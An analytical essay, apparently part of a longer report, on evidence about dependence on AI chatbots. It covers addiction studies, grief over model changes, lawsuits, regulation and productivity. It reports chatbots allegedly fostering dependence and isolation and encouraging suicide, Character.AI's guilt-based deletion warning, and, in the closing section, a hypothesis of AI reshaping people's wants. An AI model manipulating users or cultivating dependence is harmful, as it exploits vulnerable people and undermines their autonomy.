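A behavioural addiction is a compulsive habit, such as gambling, that involves no drug. The psychologist Mark Griffiths identified six components of such addictions, and two studies have looked for them in chatbot users' own accounts. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly at the University of British Columbia, analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments by people who described their own chatbot use as addictive. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour,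 Brofsky and colleagues, 2025), by a team mainly at Drexel University, analysed 318 posts about Character.AI by people who seemed to be between 13 and 17.

| Component | Meaning | British Columbia | Drexel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | The habit dominates a person's thoughts | 55% | 14% felt attached to their bots |
| Conflict | It interferes with other parts of life | 32% | 19% felt frustrated with their own use |
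| Relapse | Attempts to cut down fail | 23% | 5% quit and then returned |
| Withdrawal | Going without it causes distress | 19% | 7% disliked changes to the app |
| Mood modification | The person uses it to change how they feel | 14% | 4% used it to feel better |
| Tolerance | The person needs more of it for the same effect | Not observed in this form | 4% said casual use had become serious |

The two sets of figures are not comparable. The British Columbia percentages are shares of the 197 entries that mentioned any symptom, while the Drexel percentages are shares of all 318 posts and cover only the most common sign of each component.

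Some of the posts describe serious disruption. One teenager skipped classes to use Character.AI and spent every break and lunch on it. Another reported 89 hours of screen time in a week, or nearly 13 hours a day. Others had stopped drawing, writing or answering their friends. In the British Columbia study, a user who kept deleting and reinstalling the app said that doing anything else made their chest hurt.

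Other evidence fits the six components less well. Namvarpour and colleagues counted annoyance at app updates, which appears in 22 posts, as a sign of withdrawal, but people also complain about updates to their email. Only five posts describe thinking about the characters after quitting. Shen and colleagues did not find that users needed more and more time to get the same effect. Instead, users opened more conversations and relied on chatbots for more kinds of task, which the researchers suggest may be a different form of tolerance. But those users may just have been learning what the software could do.

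Neither study can show how common these problems are, because both teams searched for words such as "addiction" and "dependent" and kept only the relevant results. Searching this way finds people who already call themselves addicted, and they are likely to report signs of addiction.

In some of the Drexel posts, teenagers explained why they started. They mentioned coping with stress (39 posts), loneliness (24) and mental health support (13) more often than creativity (10) or boredom (8). But most posts included no reason, and unhappy teenagers may be more likely than bored ones to write about their use.

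### Roleplay, companionship and endless questions

Shen and colleagues identified a main pattern of use in 224 of their 334 entries. In 125, people had become absorbed in fictional worlds they created with chatbots, often with several characters and a continuing story. In 86, people treated a chatbot as a friend, relative or partner. The other 13 concerned people who could not stop asking questions and felt they were being productive.

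The worry about intimacy applies most directly to the 86 entries about companionship. Roleplay can include a romance with a favourite character, but it also attracts people who want to escape from their lives. In 22 entries, users mentioned maladaptive daydreaming, fantasising so much that it interferes with daily life. Some had struggled with it long before they tried a chatbot, so the chatbot may have worsened an existing problem.

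The researchers attribute all three patterns to what they call the "AI genie", meaning that users can get exactly what they want with almost no effort. This differs from the slot-machine explanation discussed earlier, in which uncertain rewards keep people coming back, because the genie's appeal is that it grants wishes reliably. However, one user also blamed the variety of the replies.

In three entries, people liked confiding in an AI because they could not hurt it. De Freitas proposes the opposite, that companions hold people's attention by seeming to need care. Character.AI has nevertheless appealed to guilt by warning users who tried to delete their accounts that they would lose their chats and "the love that we shared". The warning about chats is useful, but the mention of love exploits people's reluctance to abandon someone. One user called the message manipulative, though it is unclear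 from the posts whether it made anyone stay.

### Whether it is addiction

Dongwook Yoon, the senior researcher on the British Columbia study, complains in UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* that some researchers deny AI addiction is a real problem. The article acknowledges that AI addiction is not a clinical diagnosis.

Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their co-authors were more sceptical in a review of 12 studies of chatbots and social robots, published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. According to Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, they concluded that the studies do not show either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. The team had lost the records of their original database search and had to reconstruct their list of studies, and they don't claim the list is complete. The review covers work only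 up to 2025, so it does not include the British Columbia paper.

A bond counts as attachment in the strict sense only if it shows all four signs described earlier, from seeking closeness to gaining confidence. Liking a chatbot or using it every day is not enough. In one of the 12 studies, a survey of students who used Replika, 90% were lonely and 90% felt at least moderately supported by the app. This suggests that Replika comforted them, but it doesn't show that they were attached to it, since people can also get comfort from things they aren't attached to, such as a novel.

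De Freitas thinks that users of companions meet this standard, but he is least sure of the evidence about confidence, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. Researchers could test whether companions make users more confident by giving long-term users a difficult task, such as meeting strangers, and checking whether a few minutes with their companion beforehand makes them bolder than a few minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot.

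Addiction requires a person to lose control of a habit, let it crowd out other priorities, or carry on despite harm. The World Health Organization's definition of gaming disorder includes all three, typically over 12 months. To show that some chatbot users meet a similar standard, clinicians would need to interview them, follow them for about a year, check what they say against evidence such as school attendance, and rule out other explanations. The teenager who skipped classes, for example, may have been addicted to Character.AI, or may have been avoiding bullies at school and using the app to pass the time.

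Questionnaires don't solve the problem. In a survey of 123 Replika users cited in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, those with better relationships with their companion reported more signs of withdrawal. Dagnino and colleagues describe research in which users feel "incomplete" without AI. But *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that scales adapted from addiction research may confuse emotional dependence with practical dependence. A student who panics when ChatGPT goes down the night before a deadline could score highly on these scales without feeling any affection for it.

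The claim that some users become dependent and suffer for it does not require a diagnosis. A pupil who misses lessons and can't stop using AI is worse off whatever psychiatrists call the condition. The Reddit studies are good evidence that such people exist, unless most of the posters are exaggerating or inventing their stories.

### Grief after Replika and GPT-4o changed

In February 2023 Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. Adult subscribers in other countries lost the feature too, and some experienced this as a romantic rejection. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and cut off most people's access to the older model. Users reportedly found GPT-5 colder.

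De Freitas and colleagues treated the two updates as natural experiments. They collected 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, and compared posts from the 30 days before each update with posts from the 30 days after. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Posts expressing sadness or anger about a loss also became more common. Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

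This is stronger evidence of cause than the Reddit study of new Replika users described in the previous section, because the companies chose the dates. Separate breakups can't explain why so many people became unhappy in the same month. But an unpopular update also draws angry people to a forum, so the share of negative posts may have risen more than users' distress did. People who had paid for a feature and lost it also had an ordinary reason to complain.

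The larger change on the Replika forum may reflect the app's focus on intimacy. But OpenAI had announced its update in advance while Replika had not, so the lack of warning could explain part of the difference.

The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* describes a study by Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University, who analysed 1,482 posts from a campaign to save GPT-4o. Lai found that users grieved for the model much as they would for a friend who had died. OpenAI restored the model as an option and later scheduled its final shutdown for 13 February 2026.

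Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in August 2025 that people's attachment to AI models seemed stronger than their attachment to earlier technology. The Guardian quotes him as calling it a mistake to suddenly remove models that users depended on "in their workflows". Some of the protest may therefore have come from people who had lost a tool for work rather than a companion.

Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI’s new normal* describes a clearer case of emotional dependence. Abbey, a 45-year-old single mother, considered herself married to Lucian, a companion that ran on ChatGPT. She was trying, with a human therapist's help, to cut her time with Lucian from 15 hours a day to eight. Such heavy use leaves little time for anything else, so it would be worrying even if OpenAI had never withdrawn a model.

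Grief alone is weaker evidence of harmful dependence, because people also grieve for friends who did them good. De Freitas says that attachment to an AI can make people more resilient but also leaves them vulnerable to the company's decisions. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* leans more towards addiction, comparing the anger and distress after Replika's change to withdrawal. A month of misery is consistent with either interpretation.

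The editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* proposes a way to distinguish harmful bonds from ordinary ones. Researchers would check whether people who can't adapt to losing one particular AI companion suffer lasting distress or disruption, beyond what their general dependence on AI would predict. They would have to follow the same people for months, so an analysis of forum posts from a single month would not be enough.

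Better-designed endings might reduce the distress. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, found that people's reactions depended on how human they thought their companion was, how much agency they attributed to it and whether the loss seemed final. They report that no platform has designed a way to end these relationships. They also expect endings to become more frequent as governments require companies to protect vulnerable users, so laws meant to reduce dependence may cause some grief at first.

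### Lawsuits against chatbot companies

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with Character.AI chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October, alleging that the app's design had made her son dependent and that he had withdrawn from his normal life. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of her claims to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The Indian Express, citing Reuters, reports that Google and Character.AI settled the case in January 2026. No jury therefore decided whether the app had made Setzer dependent or contributed to his death.

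The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT started as a homework helper and became their son's closest confidant, that it discouraged him from turning to his family, and that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to foster psychological dependence. OpenAI denied responsibility that November, arguing that Raine had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had repeatedly urged him to seek help. The Indian Express mentioned no verdict or settlement when it described the case in October 2026.

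In March 2026 the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, alleged in a lawsuit that Gemini had acted as Gavalas's wife, deepened his delusions and encouraged his suicide. According to the complaint, Google designed Gemini to stay in character and to keep users engaged through emotional dependence. Google responded that Gemini had identified itself as an AI and referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline many times.

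It is especially hard to establish whether chatbots cause delusions. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, which treats heavy chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction, discusses a case report of psychosis that began around a period of immersive use. Such use may be a cause of psychosis or a result of it. Courts have an advantage over most researchers because they can examine chat logs, which record what a chatbot told a particular user day by day. But even a complete log can't show whether the user would have become psychotic without the chatbot.

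In October 2026 eight states also sued OpenAI. According to Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026), they say that ChatGPT broke state consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults. The case was weeks old at the time of the report, and no court had ruled on these claims. A family suing over a death has to show that the chatbot contributed to it, while a state can usually win a consumer protection case by showing that a company misled its customers. A win on those grounds would be little evidence of whether chatbots cause dependence.

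### The social media trials

Juries have already considered whether companies made social media addictive by design. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said their apps had addicted her as a child. It awarded her $6 million, and both companies said they would appeal. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. The same week, in a case about children's safety, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law.

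The Los Angeles plaintiff blamed features such as endless scrolling, because US law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Chatbot companies may find it harder to claim that protection, since their own models write the replies. But people keep using a chatbot mostly because of its replies, so the companies can argue more strongly that liability would restrict speech.

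The verdict does not settle whether social media is clinically addictive, because a civil jury hears experts who disagree and decides only whether a claim about one person is more likely true than not. But the prospect of many such verdicts could change the incentives discussed earlier for chatbot companies, because each dependent user could cost them money as well as bring in revenue.

### New York's twelve banned features

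New York has gone further than most governments in regulating how chatbots behave. Governor Kathy Hochul signed bill S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bans 12 categories of "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18. As The Indian Express describes the law, a chatbot talking to a minor must not:

- suggest that it is human, alive or capable of emotions;
- claim a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a position of authority;
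- offer personal opinions, make emotional appeals or flatter the user;
- ask emotional questions that go beyond a direct response to the user's message;
- encourage self-harm, unlawful drug or alcohol use, secrecy or isolation, or discourage the user from seeking help;
- produce sexually explicit material;
- use health or other personal information from earlier sessions;
- pursue engagement in ways that override its safety guardrails.

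The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, and can also ask a court to shut a chatbot down.

An earlier New York law, in force since November 2025, covers systems that simulate a lasting human-like relationship. It requires companies to tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours. The new law covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation and adapts to the user, which seems to include ChatGPT.

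The month-long and three-week trials described earlier give some support to the bans on claiming feelings and on flattery. The ban on using personal information is harder to justify from those trials, because memory did not make the Oxford chatbot detectably more engaging. The experiments by Williams and colleagues support it better, because their model used notes about users to single out the gullible ones. But the trials tested adults, and the law protects children, who might react more strongly or differently.

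The law leaves companies with much of their incentive to keep users engaged. A company may still train a chatbot to keep teenagers talking, provided that the training doesn't override its safety guardrails or produce a banned reply. The farewell that best kept users talking in De Freitas's experiments only hinted that the chatbot had one more thing to say, and it is unclear whether the law counts that as an emotional appeal.

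### Laws in California, Europe and China

California's 2025 law, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI where users might otherwise be misled. Companies must also have procedures for responding to suicidal users and give users they know to be minors a reminder every three hours. Legislators removed a provision in an earlier draft that would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage heavy use, so the final law addresses crises and disclosure more than dependence.

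Governor Gavin Newsom also vetoed a stricter bill in 2025 because he said it might effectively ban minors from using chatbots. In September 2026 he signed a law that takes another approach. According to the Associated Press, developers must work out how their chatbots could harm children, explain what they have done to remove those dangers, and let an independent auditor check their work. He also signed a ban on addictive social media features for users under 16.

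California's approach can adapt to harmful behaviour that no legislator anticipated, whereas New York's list makes it clearer in advance what a company must remove. But to check whether a chatbot creates dependence, an auditor needs a way to measure it, and researchers still disagree on how.

The European Union's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation since February 2025, for adults as well as children. It bans systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques if these seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, if they distort behaviour in a similarly harmful way.

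This definition is narrower than the one used so far because it requires significant harm. A farewell that keeps someone talking for another minute is manipulative, but would hardly cause significant harm. Many such minutes might, though a regulator would have to show that the technique caused the harm. It is also unclear whether loneliness counts as a vulnerability due to someone's social situation.

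China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, address dependence more directly. The country's internet regulator published a draft in December 2025 that told providers not to design services with the goal of replacing social interaction or causing addiction. Under the draft, providers would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, make it easy to leave, and intervene when someone showed signs of extreme emotion or dependence. To know when to intervene, a company would have to monitor its users' feelings closely, and it could use the same information to hold their attention.

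### Vague terms, age checks and speech

Several of New York's terms are broad or undefined. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". If a chatbot tells a 15-year-old that the opening line of his poem works well, that could be honest feedback or flattery. If he mentions that his grandfather has died and the chatbot asks how he is coping, that could count as an unprompted emotional question. A company facing a penalty of $25,000 per violation may prefer a chatbot that says as little as possible about anything personal.

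The ban on using personal information from earlier sessions may also make it harder for a chatbot to protect a user at risk. Suppose a girl tells a chatbot on Monday that she has thought about suicide, and on Thursday asks a question that would be harmless from anyone else. The law seems to forbid the chatbot from connecting the two conversations, although it could still react to warning signs in Thursday's.

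Age checks affect adults too, because a company can't identify minors without checking everyone else. New York allows a company to accept a user's word only if the user claims to be under 18. Companies must offer more than one way to prove age, including at least one that needs no government document and keeps the user anonymous to the company. They must also delete the age information immediately. These rules reduce the privacy risk, but people may still hesitate to confide in a service that has asked them to prove their age.

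The objection about speech is strongest where a law restricts what a chatbot may say. American courts usually apply stricter scrutiny to laws that single out particular content than to laws that regulate conduct, and a ban on personal opinions looks like a restriction on content. New York could reply that a program has no opinions to express and that the state is regulating a defective product. The judge in the Setzer case was open to a similar argument, but her decision came early in the proceedings and doesn't bind New York courts.

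### Whether restrictions reduce harm

Companies have also imposed their own restrictions. Character.AI began limiting open-ended chat for users under 18 in November 2025. OpenAI changed how ChatGPT replies to emotionally reliant users, as the previous section described.

The Drexel posts, which end in April 2025, offer some evidence about older restrictions. In 17 of them, teenagers said they had stopped using Character.AI because stricter filters had made it dull or frustrating. One had spent more than ten hours a day on it. But another six described trying similar sites, and Namvarpour and colleagues point out that the filters did not address the needs that had drawn teenagers to the app. In 18 posts, teenagers said they used it less because of new friends, partners or other commitments.

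The British Columbia study suggests that replacing the habit works better than simply trying to stop. Among people who tried to break the habit directly, often by deleting the app, 13 found it helpful and 15 did not. Of the 19 people absorbed in roleplay who turned to hobbies or other creative outlets, 18 found that helpful. Making real connections helped all four people with companion-style attachments who tried it, but none of the three roleplayers who did. These numbers are tiny, and people who found a hobby they enjoyed may have been less dependent to begin with.

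Reminders that a chatbot is not human, which both New York and California require, seem less likely to help much. Karen Shen, who led the British Columbia study, told UBC News that some users don't realise they aren't talking to a person, and that a reminder could help them. But many of the people who grieved for GPT-4o knew it was a program, and disclosure did not weaken the effect of flattery in the experiments described earlier.

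New York's law will make a better test possible. Researchers could ask teenagers there and in states without similar rules the same questions about dependence, sleep and time with friends, before and after January 2027. If the banned features cause harm, New York's teenagers should improve relative to the others. The comparison would understate the benefit if companies applied the New York rules nationwide, or if many New York teenagers got around the age checks.

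## Whether dependence lowers productivity

Dependence on AI could reduce what people produce in three ways. They could talk to a chatbot when they would otherwise have worked, studied or slept. They could have less reason to work, because good company and entertainment now cost them almost nothing. Or they could lose skill and persistence by letting AI think for them.

Lost time and a weaker motive to work both result from wanting to be with the chatbot, but a person can lose skill without that desire. An accountant who finds ChatGPT dull and uses it only to build spreadsheets could still forget how to build one herself. So even strong evidence that AI erodes skill would not show that AI makes people less productive by manipulating their desires.

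Economists usually define productivity as output per hour. Someone who works fewer hours produces less in total but is not less productive by this definition, while a worker who is tired or has lost skills produces less per hour. The worry is about total output, so both kinds of loss matter.

### Time taken from work, study and sleep

Some of the self-described addicts in the previous section said they had missed lessons because of a companion app. But the trial in which people gave up AI assistants for two weeks found no detectable change in time spent working, though few of its participants used ChatGPT for company. The closest large-scale evidence is about phone apps, especially games.

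*Digital Distractions with Peer Influence* (Barwick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) linked the phone records of students at a Chinese university to their grades and their first wages after graduating. To avoid a selection effect, the researchers used two outside events that changed app use. One was the 2020 release of the hit game *Genshin Impact*, which had a larger effect on students who had played video games a lot before university. The other was China's 2019 limit on gaming by minors, which also reduced app use among students who had underage friends to play with.

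Students whose app use was one standard deviation higher got grades 0.36 standard deviations lower and earned 2.3% less in their first jobs. Location data showed that app use reduced time in study halls and made students miss lectures or arrive late. Heavy users also slept less and applied for fewer jobs. They were more likely than others to recognise that gaming is addictive, so the researchers suspect that they lack self-control rather than awareness.

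An hour with an AI companion could displace an hour of study, just as an hour of gaming does. But games also affect the people nearby. The university assigned roommates at random, and students whose roommates used apps one standard deviation more earned 0.9% less, partly because they started using apps more too. A private conversation with a chatbot gives a roommate less to join in with. The estimates also cover all app use, which takes up hours of many students' days, whereas most people who use AI for company do so less than once a day.

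### Video games and young men's working hours

A person who never skips work may still choose to work less if his free time becomes more enjoyable. In *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men*, Aguiar, Bils and colleagues (2020) tried to measure how much video games had this effect. They used the American Time Use Survey, in which people report how they spent the previous day. Men aged 21 to 30 worked an average of 38.4 hours a week in 2004–7 and 36.6 hours in 2014–17. Meanwhile, their time on games and other recreational computing rose from 3.3 to 6.1 hours a week.

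These figures alone don't show whether games drew men away from work, because men who lose their jobs have more time for games. To separate the two explanations, the researchers estimated how people divide extra free time when they gain it for reasons other than games. The recession that began in 2007 hit some states and industries harder than others, so they compared groups of young men who had gained different amounts of leisure. Where leisure was 1% higher, recreational computing was about 2.48% higher, but eating, sleeping and personal care were only 0.76% higher. The researchers call computing a "leisure luxury", an activity that takes up a larger share of people's free time as they get more of it.

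They then worked out how much computing should have grown if it had not become more attractive. Young men's time for sleep, food and personal care rose by 6.7%, which implies growth in computing of about

$$6.7\% \times \frac{2.48}{0.76} \approx 22\%.$$

The actual growth was 60% on the logarithmic scale that the researchers used, so they attributed the remaining 38% to better games and computers. (On an ordinary scale, going from 3.3 to 6.1 hours is a rise of 85%.)

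The last step converts this improvement into hours of work. Under the researchers' main assumptions, the value of an extra hour of free time, $q$, rose by

$$\Delta \ln q \approx \frac{s}{\varepsilon} \times 0.38 = \frac{0.078}{1.19} \times 0.38 \approx 0.025,$$

where $s$ is the share of leisure that young men spent on computing, and $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly people's leisure responds to the value of their time. An hour off that is worth 2.5% more affects the decision to work in the same way as a 2.5% pay cut. Earlier research suggests that a 1% pay cut reduces hours by about 0.86%, which gives a fall of 2.2%, or about 50 minutes a week.

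That is nearly half of the fall in young men's working hours, and almost three-quarters of the gap between their fall and that of older men. The researchers found no such effect for older men and a smaller one for young women. Other plausible assumptions give estimates from 1.5% to 5.2% for young men. By the same method, better computer leisure explains only about a tenth of the sharp drop in work during the recession, so the method does not automatically attribute any fall in work to games.

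### Criticisms of the video-game estimate

Kimbrough (2019), in *Xboxes and Ex-workers*, examined the same survey and concluded that a fall in employers' demand for young men was the more likely cause. He found that gaming had mostly replaced television. Among young men who were neither working nor studying full-time, total time spent on games, television and films fell by at least an hour a week. If games had drawn these men out of work, we might expect the total to have risen.

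Aguiar and his co-authors checked whether people treat games and television as substitutes. On days with major sports broadcasts, people watched about 11 minutes more television but spent no less time on games or computers. This makes it less likely that games fill the time that television used to take, but changes on a single day are weak evidence of how habits change over ten years.

Kimbrough also found that men who had left a job within the past few months did not spend significantly more time gaming than men who were still employed. This counts against the idea that they left their jobs to play games. But few people in any survey have just left a job, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

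His own explanation is that gaming became more acceptable for men in their early twenties, especially those without jobs. The increase was concentrated among men living with their parents, who went from about two hours of gaming a week to more than six, while other young men stayed below three. Living at home may also allow them to work less. Chicago Booth reports that 46% of young men without jobs lived with a parent or close relative in 2000, and 67% in 2015.

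A further criticism, from the Manhattan Institute's *More Gaming Doesn't Mean Less Work*, is that young men without jobs played games for 2.5 more hours a week but also spent 4.7 more hours looking for work or studying, and their total leisure fell. The recession may partly explain this, because it left many men who wanted to work unemployed.

The estimate is therefore plausible but far from settled. It also can't show whether games changed what young men want, because the method treats a general change in tastes as an improvement in the games. If the games did get better, a man who gives up 50 minutes of work to play them may be happier with his week, even though he produces less.

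### Whether AI companions would act like games

For companions to reduce working hours in the same way, people would have to treat them as a leisure luxury. In the model behind the estimate, improving an activity makes free time more valuable only if

$$\beta > \frac{1}{\varepsilon} = \frac{1}{1.19} \approx 0.84,$$

where $\beta$ is the percentage by which people increase the activity when their leisure grows by 1%. Below that level, people get what they want from the improved activity in less time, and have slightly more reason to work. Computing is well above the threshold at 2.48. Socialising is below it at 0.46, although that estimate is imprecise enough that the true figure could be on either side.

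The effect on productivity therefore depends a good deal on whether a companion is more like a friend or a game. A better companion may satisfy someone who wants half an hour of sympathy after work in only twenty minutes, but it may keep someone who is building an open-ended fictional world up all night. In the Reddit study described earlier, roleplay was more common than companionship among people who called themselves addicted, so the comparison with games seems better for heavy users.

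Researchers could test this by following people whose working hours had been cut for reasons unrelated to AI, and measuring how much of their new free time went to AI companions. They would need a survey that asks about companions separately, because the recreational computing category that Aguiar and his co-authors used combines online chatting with games, social media and browsing.

To work less, users would also need some other income, or relatives willing to support them. Their jobs would have to let them cut back a little, or staying at home would have to appeal to them enough to make them quit.

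A companion could also reduce work in a way that games do not, by making people care less about earning. Some people work partly so that they can afford to go out, marry or raise children, and a companion might weaken that motive if it satisfied their desire for a partner. The video-game estimate doesn't measure this effect because the model assumes that the value people place on extra money stays the same. A companion could also increase work if it comforted a lonely man enough that he went to work.

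The total effect depends on how many people work less. If the 4% of British adults who use AI for company every day all had jobs and cut their hours by the 2.2% estimated for games, total hours worked would fall by less than 0.1%. For a 1% fall, the same people would have to cut their hours by a quarter. A loss that large is conceivable for someone who talks to an AI companion for most of the day, but not for the typical daily user.

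### Performance after AI help ends

The evidence that AI can erode skill is much more direct. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. According to Knowledge at Wharton, one group practised mathematics with a chatbot similar to ChatGPT, another used a version with teacher input that gave hints instead of answers, and a third had only ordinary materials such as textbooks.

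KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without one, but scored 17% worse on a later test taken without it. Students with a version that gave hints solved 127% more practice problems, but did only about as well on the test as those who had practised alone. The harm therefore seems to depend on whether the chatbot gives students the answer.

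Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, looked for similar effects in adults after 10 to 15 minutes of AI use. In their first experiment, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already supplied with the solutions. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%.

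Part of that difference probably came from how the researchers selected participants for the analysis. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but solving three was easy with an AI that could give the answers. This removed 26% of the group that worked alone and only 3% of the AI group, so more weak participants remained in the AI group.

Their second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this by testing everyone before introducing the AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, or 0.20 standard deviations, with the AI group solving 71% and the other group 77%. The AI group skipped 10% of the problems and the other group 7%, a difference that chance could easily explain. So the evidence that a short session with AI hurts performance is stronger than the evidence that it makes people give up, although the researchers report finding both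 effects again in a third experiment, on reading comprehension.

How people used the AI seems to matter. The 61% who said they used it mainly to get answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people with no AI. Participants chose how to use it, so this comparison is not randomised. Those who had the AI but ignored it did best, at 89%, which suggests they were more able or more determined to begin with.

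Participants could also skip a problem without losing pay. An employee who gives up on a task may have to explain why, so a small loss of persistence in an online experiment might not appear at work. But an employee may use AI for years, and none of these experiments shows whether the effect grows or fades over time.

Some workplace evidence comes from a Polish study of doctors at four medical centres that began using an AI system to help spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Zhou (2025) reviews the study for specialists in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. In examinations without AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the system was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the 95% confidence interval for this fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small or very large.

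The doctors were experienced, and missing an adenoma has more serious consequences than getting a fraction wrong. However, the study did not assign examinations at random. Once AI was available, the doctors may have used it for some kinds of patient more than others, which would have changed the mix of patients they examined without it. The study also covered only one AI system and 19 doctors, as The Decoder points out.

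### Rising output and falling skill

People can lose unaided skill and still produce more, because they usually have AI to help them. In the Turkish trial, a student who solved 100 problems alone would have solved about 148 with the chatbot. If relying on it reduced her unaided performance to 83, she would still solve more problems overall than before unless she had to work without it more than about three-quarters of the time. This is only an illustration, because the gain was measured on practice problems and the loss on a test.

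Productivity depends on output, so falling skill can reduce it only where people have to work without AI, correct its mistakes or do the parts of a job that it can't. The loss of self-reliance is a separate concern, about enfeeblement.

Randomised experiments show that AI can raise output at work. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three field experiments in which companies gave a random subset of their developers an AI tool that suggested code as they typed. Across 4,867 developers, those who used the tool completed 26% more tasks. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers, who have the most left to learn, gained the most.

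Newer tools write whole programs, but they increase coding activity more than they increase finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Coding activity rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code, by 140% once developers also had agents that work alongside them, and by 180% once they had agents that work alone. Yet MIT Sloan reports that the number of projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues also found a moderate increase in new apps on four major marketplaces, but no increase in total app use.

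They attribute the difference to the work that people still have to do. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two count equally, this implies

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where $Y$ is finished output, $A$ is the part of the work that AI does, $H$ is the part that people do, and all three start at 1. If $A$ rises by 180% to 2.8 while $H$ stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

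When human work is the bottleneck, a modest loss of skill can cancel a very large gain in what AI does. Under the same formula, if people also became 10% less effective at their part, the gain in output would fall from 24% to 12%, and if they became 20% less effective, it would disappear. The equal weights are an assumption, and nobody has shown that developers are losing skill at this rate.

Code review is one such bottleneck. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company with a "2x mandate" for AI, where the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. By the end, AI wrote about 90% of them. The number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, and the share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

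This company produced more code, though some of the growth could have come from hiring more developers. It is less clear that the company produced more of value. The larger volume of code will be worth less if the AI reviewers miss faults that a person would have caught, and that loss might not appear until the software fails. People normally learn to catch such faults by solving problems themselves, so the Turkish result is a concern if junior developers learn by asking AI for answers.

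Most developers in these studies presumably used AI as a tool, and none were recruited because they were emotionally dependent on it. Their gains are good evidence against the idea that relying on AI for work generally lowers output, but they don't show how spending every evening with an AI companion affects a person's work. Researchers could test this by adding payroll and attendance records to a long trial that compares people using companion apps with a group that has no companion.

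## Whether dependence could weaken social organisation

Social organisation covers everything people do together, from maintaining a marriage to running a choir, a trade union or a state. Several groups of researchers argue that AI could weaken it. Some expect AI to do so by changing what people want, while others expect damage even if people's desires stay the same.

### AI that simplifies social life

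Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) make the argument closest to the original worry in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*. They imagine a very capable AI that reliably acts on people's intentions. Because those intentions depend partly on what happens to people, the AI can succeed either by giving them what they want or by making them want things that are easier to provide. This extends the formal argument about engagement to a whole society.

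Some wants, such as a craving for a particular dish, are much easier to change than others, such as hunger. Mitelut and colleagues suggest that an unsafe AI might rank people's goals by how easy they are to change and put pressure on the easiest ones. They expect social life to be an early target because human relationships may be harder to model than physical or biological systems, so simplifying them would make the AI's task easier. For example, a man with a wife, a brother and five friends makes plans that depend on all of them. If he spoke only to an AI companion, his wishes would be much easier to predict.

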